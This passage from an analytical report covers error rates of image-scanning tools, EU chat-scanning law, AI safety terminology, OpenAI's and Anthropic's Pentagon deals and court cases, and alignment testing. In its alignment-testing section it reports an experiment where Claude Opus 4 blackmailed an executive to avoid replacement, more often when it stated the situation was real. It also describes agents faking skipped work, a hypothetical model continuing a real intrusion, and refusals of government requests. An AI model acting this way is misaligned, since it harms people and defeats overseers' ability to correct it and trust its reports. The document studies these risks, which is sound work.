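For 100,000 photographs and a *p* of one in a million, *λ* is 0.1 and the chance is far below one in a trillion. If *p* were one in 10,000, the chance would be about one in four million, and at one in 5,000 it would be about 2%. The one-in-a-trillion figure therefore depended on the error rate for single pictures, for which Apple said it had left a "drastic safety margin". It also depended on errors in different pictures being independent, which is harder to guarantee. A parent may take 40 nearly identical pictures of a child in the bath, and if one of them falsely matches, many of the others may too.

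Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, later tested NeuralHash on unaltered photographs. If its codes were spread evenly, they would have needed about 280 trillion pictures to expect two with the same code. They found several such pairs among about 65,000 photographs of faces, and Apple reproduced the results. The results show that NeuralHash confuses faces much more often than the length of its codes suggests. They don't refute the figure for accounts, because 65,000 pictures make about two billion pairs and Apple required 30 matches.

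Apple's figure also covered only accidental matches. Researchers soon showed that they could alter a harmless picture to give it the same code as a listed one. A malicious person could then send that picture to somebody else. The figure did not address fears that governments would make Apple search for other things, such as banned political images. Apple withdrew the plan.

#### The European error rates

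EU law allows companies to scan private messages and requires those that do to report their errors. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) collects these reports, whose figures are hardly comparable.

| Company | Error rate for 2024 | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.54% | Flags that human reviewers rejected, out of 1,834 flags |
| Meta | 0.12% | Items restored after appeals, out of 1.5 million it acted on |
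| Yubo | 13% | Flags for grooming or new images on which moderators took no action |
| LinkedIn | 0% | Account restrictions reversed (none), out of appeals (none) |
| Microsoft | Not given | Said it had too little data |

LinkedIn's figure is meaningless because it comes from dividing zero by zero. Like other error rates based on appeals, Meta's can miss mistakes that users didn't challenge, and they challenged only about 5% of its decisions. Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, looks worst partly because it had the harder job of recognising new images and grooming, which is when an adult approaches a child online for sexual abuse.

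The Commission also cites an estimate that PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used matching tool, makes no more than one false match in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this to a 2019 statement by Hany Farid, who helped to create the tool, and found no explanation of how he had calculated it. When they compared different pictures with one another, they found a false match after 25,000 pictures at the loosest setting and 131,000 at the strictest. That is roughly one pair in 300 million and one in nine billion. Even the strictest setting gave a false-match rate several times higher than one in 50 billion, if that figure refers to pairs. If it refers to pictures checked against a whole database, the gap is much wider, because each picture then has perhaps millions of chances to match. Their test pictures were not a sample of private messages, so the rate in real use could be lower.

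Software for finding new images has a more serious problem. Thorn, an American charity that makes such software, says that 99% of its classifier's flags can be correct. The Commission takes this to mean a false positive rate of 0.1%. Both figures can be true only if at least 9% of the files scanned are abuse images. Microsoft found about 26,000 such items among the 9.6 billion it scanned in 2024, or three in a million. At that rate, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 false flags for every three correct ones.

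A mistaken flag can do lasting damage. In 2022 the *New York Times* described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture, and the company closed his account. Google refused to restore the account even after the police cleared him.

#### The case for scanning

Child-protection groups argue that nothing can replace platforms' own searches for child abuse material, because abused children are often unable to report the abuse and the people who trade pictures of it won't. The EPP Group, the largest in the European Parliament, says these voluntary searches have produced up to 99% of reports of abuse material. Europol, the EU's police agency, processed 1.1 million reports for 24 European countries in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*.

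A victim of abuse suffers again each time somebody shares a picture of it, even if the abuse ended years ago. The Commission says that police identified thousands of children in 2023 and 2024, and that companies removed millions of images and videos from circulation. Matching is also fairly private, because the software compares codes and nobody has to look at private family photographs. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that compiles lists of known images, calls matching effective and privacy-preserving.

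The groups want the law to cover new images and grooming as well. A known image is evidence of past abuse, but a new one may come from a child whom somebody is still abusing, and detecting grooming can stop an adult before the child sends any picture. The American centre that collects companies' reports received 7,691 reports of grooming concerning the EU in 2022 and 106,069 in 2024. When the EU let its rules lapse in April 2026, Protect Children, a Finnish organisation, accused it of turning its back on millions of victims and survivors.

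Some supporters have exaggerated the number of missed reports. The EPP Group claimed that the lapse caused companies to miss as many as 55,000 reports a day. That would be 20 million a year, close to the worldwide total for 2024. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, puts the EU total that year at 708,894, or about 1,900 a day.

Breyer's *Chat control evaluation report* also attacks the Commission's reasoning. The Commission admitted that its data were "insufficient" to decide whether the scanning was proportionate, then concluded that there were no indications that it was disproportionate. Breyer is right that missing data can't support this conclusion. He also complains that nobody can link the reports to convictions. This is a fair criticism of the records, but convictions are too narrow a test, since the police can rescue a child without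 convicting anyone. He puts the real error rate at 50% to 75%, citing the German police and a former commissioner. That figure probably counts reports that turned out not to describe a crime, so it could be true even if nearly every match was technically correct.

#### The law in December 2026

In July 2026, the EU restored its temporary rules on voluntary scanning until 3 April 2028. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) acknowledges that this scanning interferes with all users' privacy. A person must confirm new images and suspected grooming before a company reports them, but the rules don't require this for matches with known images, so the disputed error rate of matching matters a great deal. End-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, are exempt. This excludes WhatsApp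 and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

Negotiators are still arguing over a permanent law. At least nine governments want to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The Parliament wants to allow searches only of particular suspects, with a judge's approval. The negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave out encrypted messages. But *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, has proposed dropping the explicit protection for these messages. German lawyers warn that this could let companies scan messages on people's phones before encrypting them, much as Apple had planned to scan photographs. *EU Governments to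 Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 scientists have urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. The next talks are due on 8 December, and if they fail, the temporary rules will continue.

### Aligned with a disputed policy

A company that uses a language model to apply its written rules can easily test whether the model is aligned with them. It asks its policy staff to judge a sample of posts and counts how often the model agrees. A high agreement rate is good evidence that the model does what the company wants.

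A moderation model's alignment with company policy is not evidence that the company wants the right thing. Meta relaxed its rules on hateful insults in January 2025. A model fully aligned with the policy in force would have removed some insults the day before the change and left identical ones up the day after.

People who accept a rule may still disagree about what it means. Meta restricts praise for organisations that it classes as dangerous, including Hamas. A resident of Gaza who thanks the Hamas-run health ministry for reopening a clinic might be praising Hamas or only the reopening. If the staff who label the test posts treat the message as praise for Hamas, a model that doesn't flag it will get a lower alignment score.

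Written rules have an advantage over a classifier's training examples, because outsiders can read them and propose others. A platform could let its critics write a rival policy and run the same model under both. Suppose the two policies lead to different decisions on 40,000 posts in a million, and the model makes about 5,000 errors under each. The disagreement is then mostly about the rules, and a more accurate model would do little for the critics. If the numbers were reversed, the company and its critics would mostly want the same posts removed, and both would benefit from a more accurate model.

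## Claims that an AI model is safe or aligned

A platform that tests a moderation model against its own rules knows what the model will be used for. But companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell general-purpose models to schools, banks and armies, so a claim that one of these models is safe or aligned can end up supporting a use that nobody considered when testing it.

### Aligned models, safe systems and safe uses

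When an army uses a language model to rank buildings for attack, the model is well aligned if it does what its makers or users intend, such as ranking the buildings honestly instead of inventing evidence to finish sooner. The whole targeting system, including databases, analysts and missiles, is safe in the engineering sense if it poses no intolerable risk of harm, such as a strike on a school. The use is safe for the people in and around the buildings only if it is unlikely to hurt them, so an attack is never safe for the people the army wants to kill.

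An aligned model does not make the whole system safe. If a database lists a school as a barracks, as American databases did in Minab, a model that follows instructions will rank the school as a barracks. A system can also be safe for its operators without being safe for anyone else. For example, military engineers work hard to prevent bombs from exploding on the aircraft that carry them, but this does not protect the people being bombed.

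Alignment also depends on whose intentions count, because the company that makes a model, the customer who buys it and the person who uses it may want different things. In 2025 the commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The requests presumably concerned dangerous diseases, and refusing them might have been sensible if they had come from a stranger. Anthropic treated the refusals as a problem and worked with the government to fix it.

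A refusal may show that a model is aligned with its maker but not with its customer. Almost everyone should want a model to refuse if an officer orders a massacre, but thousands of people could die if it refuses to help the officer intercept a missile aimed at a city.

### The charge of "safety revisionism"

AI companies have borrowed many terms from safety engineering. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, accuse the companies of stripping those terms of their meaning.

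In fields such as nuclear power, somebody first has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, an engineer, suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. He thought that technologists in a democracy should estimate risks and let society decide which to accept. Once the limit is agreed, engineers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets the limit in a particular use.

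Khlaaf and Myers West criticize AI companies for deriving safety targets from safety cases. A safety case is supposed to show that a system meets an existing target, but Google DeepMind's safety framework describes a robustness target that the company sets on the basis of a safety case. Companies also promise that their models will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without quantifying that promise or defining a catastrophe.

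"Red-teaming" has also changed meaning. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack on an organisation to see whether its staff notice and respond. In AI, the term usually means trying to make a model produce harmful outputs, then adjusting its safeguards to prevent them. This can find faults in the model, but it doesn't show whether a military targeting system that uses the model is safe.

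Engineers' limits can be very demanding. They grade safety functions, such as an emergency shut-off, by how often they fail when needed, and the strictest of four grades allows at most one failure in 10,000. Suppose a system passes *n* independent tests without failing. Testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below *p* if

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, which means that *n* must be at least about 3/*p*.

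To show that a model's failure rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 tests in a row without a failure, all under conditions that resemble real use. Someone must also set an acceptable failure rate before testing can show that a model meets it.

Khlaaf and Myers West fear that the familiar words will mislead the officials who approve military systems. Their main example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that had to work out how to evaluate these models for military use. They say it looked at general capabilities instead of following traditional defence practice, and ended with the creation of an office for "rapid" experimentation. Aviation regulators approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements. Khlaaf and Myers West think that approving a model for war because it is good at puzzles makes as little sense as certifying a "vehicle" in general.

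#### Replies to the charge

Some newer tests look for hazards that the older methods were not designed to find. A hazard analysis starts from a stated use, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't list everything that millions of users will try to do with it. The AI Now Institute itself points out that people have misused Claude for fraud schemes and attempts to create malware. It is reasonable to test before release whether a model can write effective malware, even if nobody has proposed a particular use.

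Khlaaf and Myers West answer that misuse is an old problem, seen in nuclear proliferation and computer crime, and that measuring it does not replace checking whether a system will fail at its intended job. They concede that capability tests can be constructive when testers apply systematic safety thinking to them, and Khlaaf co-wrote a hazard analysis for code-writing models in 2022. Their position is therefore more moderate than some of their language suggests. Testing whether a model can write malware is useful, but the result should not count as evidence that the model can identify a barracks.

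The change in vocabulary may also have innocent causes. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) trace how "safety" in AI has spread from its engineering definition to systemic injustice, human extinction and milder harms such as damage to mental wellbeing. They attribute much of this to the technology, which can cause kinds of harm that older machines could not. They don't judge whether the change is good overall.

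Returning to the engineering definition would have a drawback that Khlaaf and Myers West do not discuss. Under that definition, an AI system that a government used to watch all its citizens could be perfectly safe, because it might never injure anyone or damage any property.

They also refuse to use average human performance as the standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. This is a good reason for caution, since one faulty model could repeat the same mistake in many places. But if a tool actually killed fewer civilians than the officers it replaced, a rule that ignored the officers' record could keep the more dangerous method in use.

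The claim that safety language made military adoption easier is harder to test. Khlaaf and Myers West show that the terms changed and that the Pentagon favoured capability tests, but not that officials would have bought less AI if companies had used the old terms. Events in 2026 suggest that the Pentagon was not looking for reassurance. In January a memorandum from Hegseth, the defence secretary, called for less "Utopian Idealism" and ordered that every AI contract permit "any lawful use". Soon afterwards he punished a supplier for insisting that its model was not safe enough for two military uses.

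### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products after the company rejected the Pentagon's terms. Late the same day, OpenAI announced its own deal for the military's classified network, according to Reuters. The next day, OpenAI described the deal's terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense.

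The company announced three red lines and also published extracts from the contract. The wording differs in ways that matter.

| Announced red line | Wording of the contract |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. From 2 March, also no system "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | The model may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control" |
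| No high-stakes automated decisions | The model may not take over decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same rules |

The contract otherwise allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes". The announced red lines on weapons and high-stakes decisions are absolute, but in these areas the contract forbids only what other rules already forbid. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the contract's clause on weapons doesn't stop OpenAI's model from directing it.

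A government could also change its policy. OpenAI replies that the contract holds the department to the laws and policies in force at the time of the agreement. In the published extract, the directive on autonomous weapons is dated January 2023, but the clause about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. OpenAI and the department could easily disagree about which version of that policy applies.

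OpenAI's critics should give it credit for the surveillance clause it added on 2 March. The clause is broader than the red line in one respect, because it covers domestic surveillance of any size. It also covers personal data that the government buys, which matters because American agencies have bought phone location records from brokers without a warrant. But the clause applies only to intentional surveillance. An agency that intercepts foreigners' messages will also pick up messages from the Americans they write to, and could argue that this was unintentional. The clause also does not protect foreigners.

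A defender could say that a company ought to defer to the law, because Congress and the courts have a much better claim than OpenAI to decide what the American military may do. A contract whose limits match the law's leaves that decision to them. This is a serious argument for the contract, but it differs from the one in the announcement, which is that OpenAI's own red lines will hold.

#### From the cloud to the weapon

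OpenAI said it was "confident" that the Pentagon could not use its models to power autonomous weapons. Besides the contract, it relied heavily on an argument about where the models run:

1. The agreement covers only models that run in the cloud, in large data centres.
2. A fully autonomous weapon needs a model on the device itself.
3. So the agreement does not permit the Pentagon to power such weapons.

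The second premise is plausible for a small drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio, but much less so for weapons in general. A cruise missile needs only coordinates, and a model in a data centre could choose them. If other software then launched the missile without human approval, the whole process would be autonomous even though the missile carried no language model. A drone with a reliable satellite link could also take orders from the cloud.

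Running its models in the cloud gives OpenAI more control, because it can keep its own safeguards in place and update the classifiers that flag violations. But a classifier given only a request to rank 100 buildings by military importance can't detect whether the answer will go to an analyst or straight to a launcher. OpenAI also promised to have its own security-cleared staff "in the loop". The announcement gives them the job of helping the government and improving the systems, but mentions no power to approve or stop a strike.

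OpenAI could terminate the contract if the government broke the agreement, but it would first have to find out about the breach. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Intercept, a news site, sued for more than 400 pages of contract records covering OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Many of the pages are heavily redacted, so outsiders would find it even harder to check for a breach.

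### Anthropic's refusal

A court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) dates the use of Claude in military operations to 2024. In 2025 Anthropic began supplying Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

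In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told its representatives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that their concerns were "understandable". He then gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk or use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

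Anthropic gave different kinds of reasons for its two limits. It thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, but a better model might remove that objection. On surveillance, it also argued that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address". A better model would make that problem worse, because a government could watch more people at less cost.

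Anthropic's two red lines did not keep Claude out of the targeting process. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon used Claude through Maven to analyse intelligence, and that it reportedly suggested targets in the Iran war. Trump's order to stop using Claude came the day before the war began and gave the Pentagon six months to comply. Neither red line ruled out suggesting targets for people to approve, so Anthropic's stand offers little support to anyone who objects to that use.

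Anthropic couldn't enforce its limits either. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that they were purely contractual and that Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored requests for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. OpenAI's criticism that rivals relied mainly on usage policies therefore had some basis. OpenAI had more technical means of enforcing its limits, although they were worded less firmly than Anthropic's.

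OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals, and each has an interest in how it describes the other. OpenAI announced that its agreement had "more guardrails" than any earlier one, including Anthropic's. In a leaked internal memo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". OpenAI did say publicly that the government should not label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and it asked the government to offer every AI company the same terms.

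Khlaaf is sceptical of both companies. According to the AI Now Institute, she told a reporter that the guardrails on generative AI are "deeply lacking" for surveillance and high-stakes decisions, and that people can easily get round them. She has also accused Anthropic of worrying about future catastrophes while neglecting ordinary errors and misuse. She read one of the company's announcements as a sign that it was "open for business", and said it was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used as marketing.

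Anthropic's refusal is evidence against the view that its safety claims are only marketing, since the company told a court that the government's response could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Anthropic also made the sort of claim that Khlaaf and Myers West ask for, about whether a model was fit for a specific military use. But even if Anthropic was right to refuse to allow Claude's use in autonomous warfare, that would not show it was right to allow Claude's use in Maven.

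### Two courts and two meanings of risk

American law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier whose products an adversary might use to sabotage a military system. Hegseth used two such laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged the two actions in separate courts.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, although the Pentagon was free to buy AI from another company. Officials had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. But the evidence showed that the company can't access or change a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left its lack of trust in the company as its only remaining justification.

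On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. That concern could apply to a future model even if Anthropic has no access to the installed one. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly argues on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, that a military can't plan properly if a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology.

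This worry is reasonable, because a commander needs to know in advance what a tool will do. But the two sides meant nearly opposite things by "risk". Anthropic feared that Claude would do something terrible because nobody stopped it, while the Pentagon feared that Claude would refuse to continue. Training a model to refuse more often would reduce the first risk and increase the second.

At the hearing in May, Katsas called Claude "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Some of the judges' concerns would apply to any supplier, and the models that replaced Claude are also black boxes.

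On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

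*Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, the technology chief of the company that built Maven, said the change had no operational impact. If he is right, Anthropic's refusal barely reduced the Pentagon's capability.

Hegseth said that "unelected tech executives" should not decide the fate of America's armed forces. Khlaaf and Myers West also object to technologists deciding how much risk the public must bear, but they want legislatures, courts and civil society to agree on explicit limits, so they would probably not welcome his solution. Allowing "all lawful purposes" takes the decision away from the company but leaves much of it to a department that writes its own policies.

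### What alignment tests can show

For years, it was unclear what many tests of alignment measured, which made them hard to rely on in arguments about trust. A 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, also titled *Safetywashing*, combined dozens of models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one measure of general capability, then checked how closely scores on safety benchmarks followed it.

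Scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general capability, including scores on a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company could therefore build a more capable model in the usual way and report the higher score as progress in safety. Other benchmarks, such as some tests of bias, had little connection with capability. On a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, more capable models got worse safety scores.

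Given the high correlation, a rising safety score is weak evidence that the developer has made any special effort, or that harmful behaviour will decline as the model becomes more knowledgeable. The improvement still has value, because a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer for someone who relies on it, whatever the reason.

Researchers have since done more to test how models behave when they have tools and a reason to misbehave. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic described an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 worked for an imaginary company and could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive. The model blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. Good behaviour in a test may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere if the model can tell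 that it is being tested.

#### Cheating by AI agents

Testers can also measure how often an AI agent cheats, for example by pretending to have done work it skipped. Suppose they run two agents many times through the same 25 scenarios, and one cheats in 1% of runs and the other in 50%.

That difference would matter to an army deciding which agent to buy. If it asked each agent to compare 1,000 proposed targets with recent satellite images, and they cheated as often as in the test, the first would skip about 10 checks and the second about 500. The real numbers could be much higher or lower if the test didn't involve targeting.

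If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent might face, a model that behaved well in all 25 could still misbehave in up to about 11% of situations. This figure comes from the same calculation that gives the 30,000 tests required for the strictest engineering grade. Repeating each scenario many times improves the estimate for that scenario but doesn't show how the model behaves in others.

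A measure of cheating also shows only whether the agent does its task honestly. An agent that never cheated would be a more reliable assistant to an army whether or not the army obeyed the law.

#### Realistic tests

A test that resembles the intended job is more informative than a general benchmark. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested each new Claude model with prompts that mimicked real uses and compared its responses with people's. This is closer to the kind of testing Khlaaf and Myers West want.

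A realistic test can go wrong in ways that a quiz can't. Suppose testers ask a model to break into an imaginary company's computers and tell it that everything is simulated, but accidentally connect it to the internet. The model finds signs that the computers it has reached belong to a real company and breaks in anyway.

Checking the network connection would prevent this break-in however reckless the model was, and a traditional hazard analysis looks for faults like a bad connection. But such an analysis might not reveal that the model would keep attacking after finding signs that its target was real. Discovering that would require studying the model's behaviour.

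Such recklessness would be especially worrying in the military, where staff run exercises on the same sort of equipment that they use in war. A model that gives too much weight to being told "this is a simulation" could do real damage if a user said so by mistake or lied to pass off a real attack as an exercise.

Armies may also use different models from the ones outsiders test. Claude Gov had fewer restrictions than the commercial Claude, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has begun deploying "military-tuned" versions of leading models. A companion article to Biddle's is headlined "The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No". If a developer retrains a model to refuse less often, tests of the commercial version may no longer show how the retrained model behaves, particularly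 when someone gives it an order it should refuse.

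## What evidence should be required

Outsiders can't test a military version of an AI model, and they often can't test a police or welfare system. An agency usually deploys a system first, and critics then have to show that it does harm. But the agency holds nearly all the evidence, so it can win the argument by keeping poor records or refusing to publish good ones. DWP, for example, withholds figures showing how many honest claimants its model refers to staff. It therefore makes sense to put the burden of proof on those who want to use the system, though people disagree about how much they should have to prove.

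### Three views of the burden of proof

One view is that the evidence should scale with the possible harm. Suppose that, compared with the baseline, a system does an amount of good *B* if it works as claimed and an amount of harm *H* if it doesn't, and that the probability that it works is *p*. Using it does more good than harm on average if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means that

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

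If the possible harm equals the possible good, the agency needs to be more than 50% sure that the system works. If the harm is nine times as large, it needs to be more than 90% sure, and if the harm is 99 times as large, more than 99%. Modest evidence might therefore be enough for software that looks for people who are missing out on benefits, but not for software that picks people to arrest.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, would also hold public bodies to a higher standard than companies, and decisions that impose a burden to a higher standard than those that offer an opportunity. They would demand more, too, where people have little choice, as defendants do.

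Others think some roles should be off limits whatever the evidence. Amnesty International campaigns for a total ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, including its development and sale. The EU's AI Act also bans several uses outright. Since February 2025 it has prohibited predicting from someone's profile or personality alone that they will commit a crime. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, an amendment added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

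A ban is a sensible response to an objection that better software would not resolve, such as Big Brother Watch's objection to mass scanning. But a ban also prevents any good the technology could do, and lawmakers often make exceptions when the benefits seem large. For example, the AI Act prohibits the police from using live facial recognition in public places, but lets national law permit it for finding missing people, preventing imminent attacks or locating suspects in serious crimes.

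The AI Now Institute wants a moratorium on military AI until rigorous evidence provides enough assurance about the systems. Unlike a permanent ban, a moratorium could end if armies produced that evidence.

Demanding too much evidence can also do harm. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates and requires too much of high-risk systems. This type of complaint is most persuasive when a good trial has already shown that a tool helps. In one such trial, in American child protection, hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. Suppose another agency's area has 200 such admissions a year and the tool would work equally well there. Each year of delay would then lead to 42 avoidable admissions.

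The agency could reduce that loss by giving the tool to a randomly chosen half of its staff. If the tool worked, it would prevent about 21 admissions in the first year, and the agency would learn whether all staff should have it. If the tool made decisions worse, only half of the families would suffer. An army can't run such an experiment with air strikes, but it can test whether software identifies buildings correctly before anyone fires at them.

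### A presumption against predicting individuals

Wang and colleagues want a presumption against what they call predictive optimization, which is using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. For example, a college might admit the applicants with the highest predicted grades, or a court might detain the defendants predicted to be most likely to reoffend.

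They illustrate the danger with an imaginary American state that replaces its minimum driving age with a model of each applicant's accident risk. The state expects to cut teenage accidents by 15% while licensing 10% more teenagers. But the model favours rich neighbourhoods, so some families move house to pass. It also works worse than the state hoped, because nobody under 16 was in the training data and the developers used speeding violations in place of accidents, which are rare.

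To see whether real systems have similar faults, Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and chose eight important systems, including COMPAS and Allegheny County's child-protection tool. They looked for seven flaws in each:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Setting high bail for someone likely to reoffend can make reoffending more likely.
- The data may measure the wrong thing, such as the cost of a patient's healthcare instead of the patient's needs.
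- The people in the training data may differ from those the system will judge.
- Some events in people's lives are very hard to predict by any method.
- Performance may differ between groups in ways that adjusting the software can't fix.
- People may be unable to challenge decisions, and letting them do so properly uses up some of the promised savings.
- People may change their behaviour to get a better score.

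Wang and colleagues found concrete or partial evidence of every flaw in every system they examined. Since they think the flaws come from the method itself, they expect new systems to share them. They conclude that anyone who wants to use such a system should first have to explain how it avoids these flaws, and they provide 27 questions for that person to answer.

The evidence for this presumption is suggestive but not conclusive, because the eight systems were not a random sample and some of the evidence came from related systems or from Wang and colleagues' own analysis. Human decision-makers share several of the flaws, since a judge can't see the future either and may set bail that makes reoffending more likely. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgment is noisy and biased, and that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms.

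They think there are often alternatives. A college could hold a lottery among qualified applicants. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities mostly prioritized simple categories, such as health workers and older people, instead of calculating each person's risk. People could understand these rules and argue about them. However, a lottery would be a poor way to set bail.

A developer can overcome the presumption, and the child-protection trial is a good example of how to start. It measured what happened to children when staff had the predictions, so it addressed the worry that good predictions may not lead to good decisions. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), including all four researchers who proposed the presumption, also stress the difference between predicting people's lives and intervening in them.

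The presumption doesn't cover most of the disputed systems in policing, welfare and war. Facial recognition identifies people without predicting their future, and PredPol made predictions about places. DWP's model estimates whether an existing request is fraudulent. But Wang and colleagues also require, at a minimum, that a system achieve the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its promoters promise, which is reasonable for all of these systems.

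### Risk thresholds and safety cases

Khlaaf and Myers West take their model of risk analysis from Chauncey Starr, the nuclear engineer. He thought analysts should identify what could go wrong, estimate how much harm it would do and to whom, and look for ways to reduce it. A public authority then sets the risk threshold, the level above which somebody has to act.

The distribution of harm matters as well as the total. Starr pointed out that people who value individuals think it worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each. DWP's median delay of one day doesn't show whether a few people had much longer delays.

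Engineers turn the threshold into a requirement for each safeguard. Suppose an army's software proposes ten civilian buildings a year as targets, and a public authority tolerates no more than one mistaken attack in 20 years. The software will propose 200 such buildings in that time, so the army needs a check that misses at most one in 200, or 0.5%. This check would have to reach level 2 on the engineers' four-grade scale of safety integrity levels.

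| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure when needed | Factor by which it reduces the risk | Clean tests needed to show that it meets the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | About 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 | About 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 | About 30,000 |

A person who reviews the software's suggestions might not even reach level 1. In the cockpit simulator experiment, students followed wrong recommendations about 65% of the time, while level 1 allows a failure rate of at most 10%. Trained analysts may do far better than students, but the army should have to show that they do.

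A police force's safety case might claim that its facial recognition cameras will lead officers to stop fewer than one innocent passer-by in 100,000, at a stated threshold and with a watchlist of at most 5,000 people. The force would need evidence of how often the software raises false alerts and how often officers reject them. It should also answer likely objections, for example that officers will check less carefully once they trust the system. If the force doubled the watchlist, it would have to revise the case.

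#### The Nimrod Review

A safety case can become mere paperwork. One produced in 2004–05 said that Britain's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft were safe. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls the 2009 findings of the official review he led. The Nimrod's manufacturers wrote the aircraft's safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds for it. The crews and engineers who worked with Nimrods had no part in it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, although nobody had properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the one that killed the crew.

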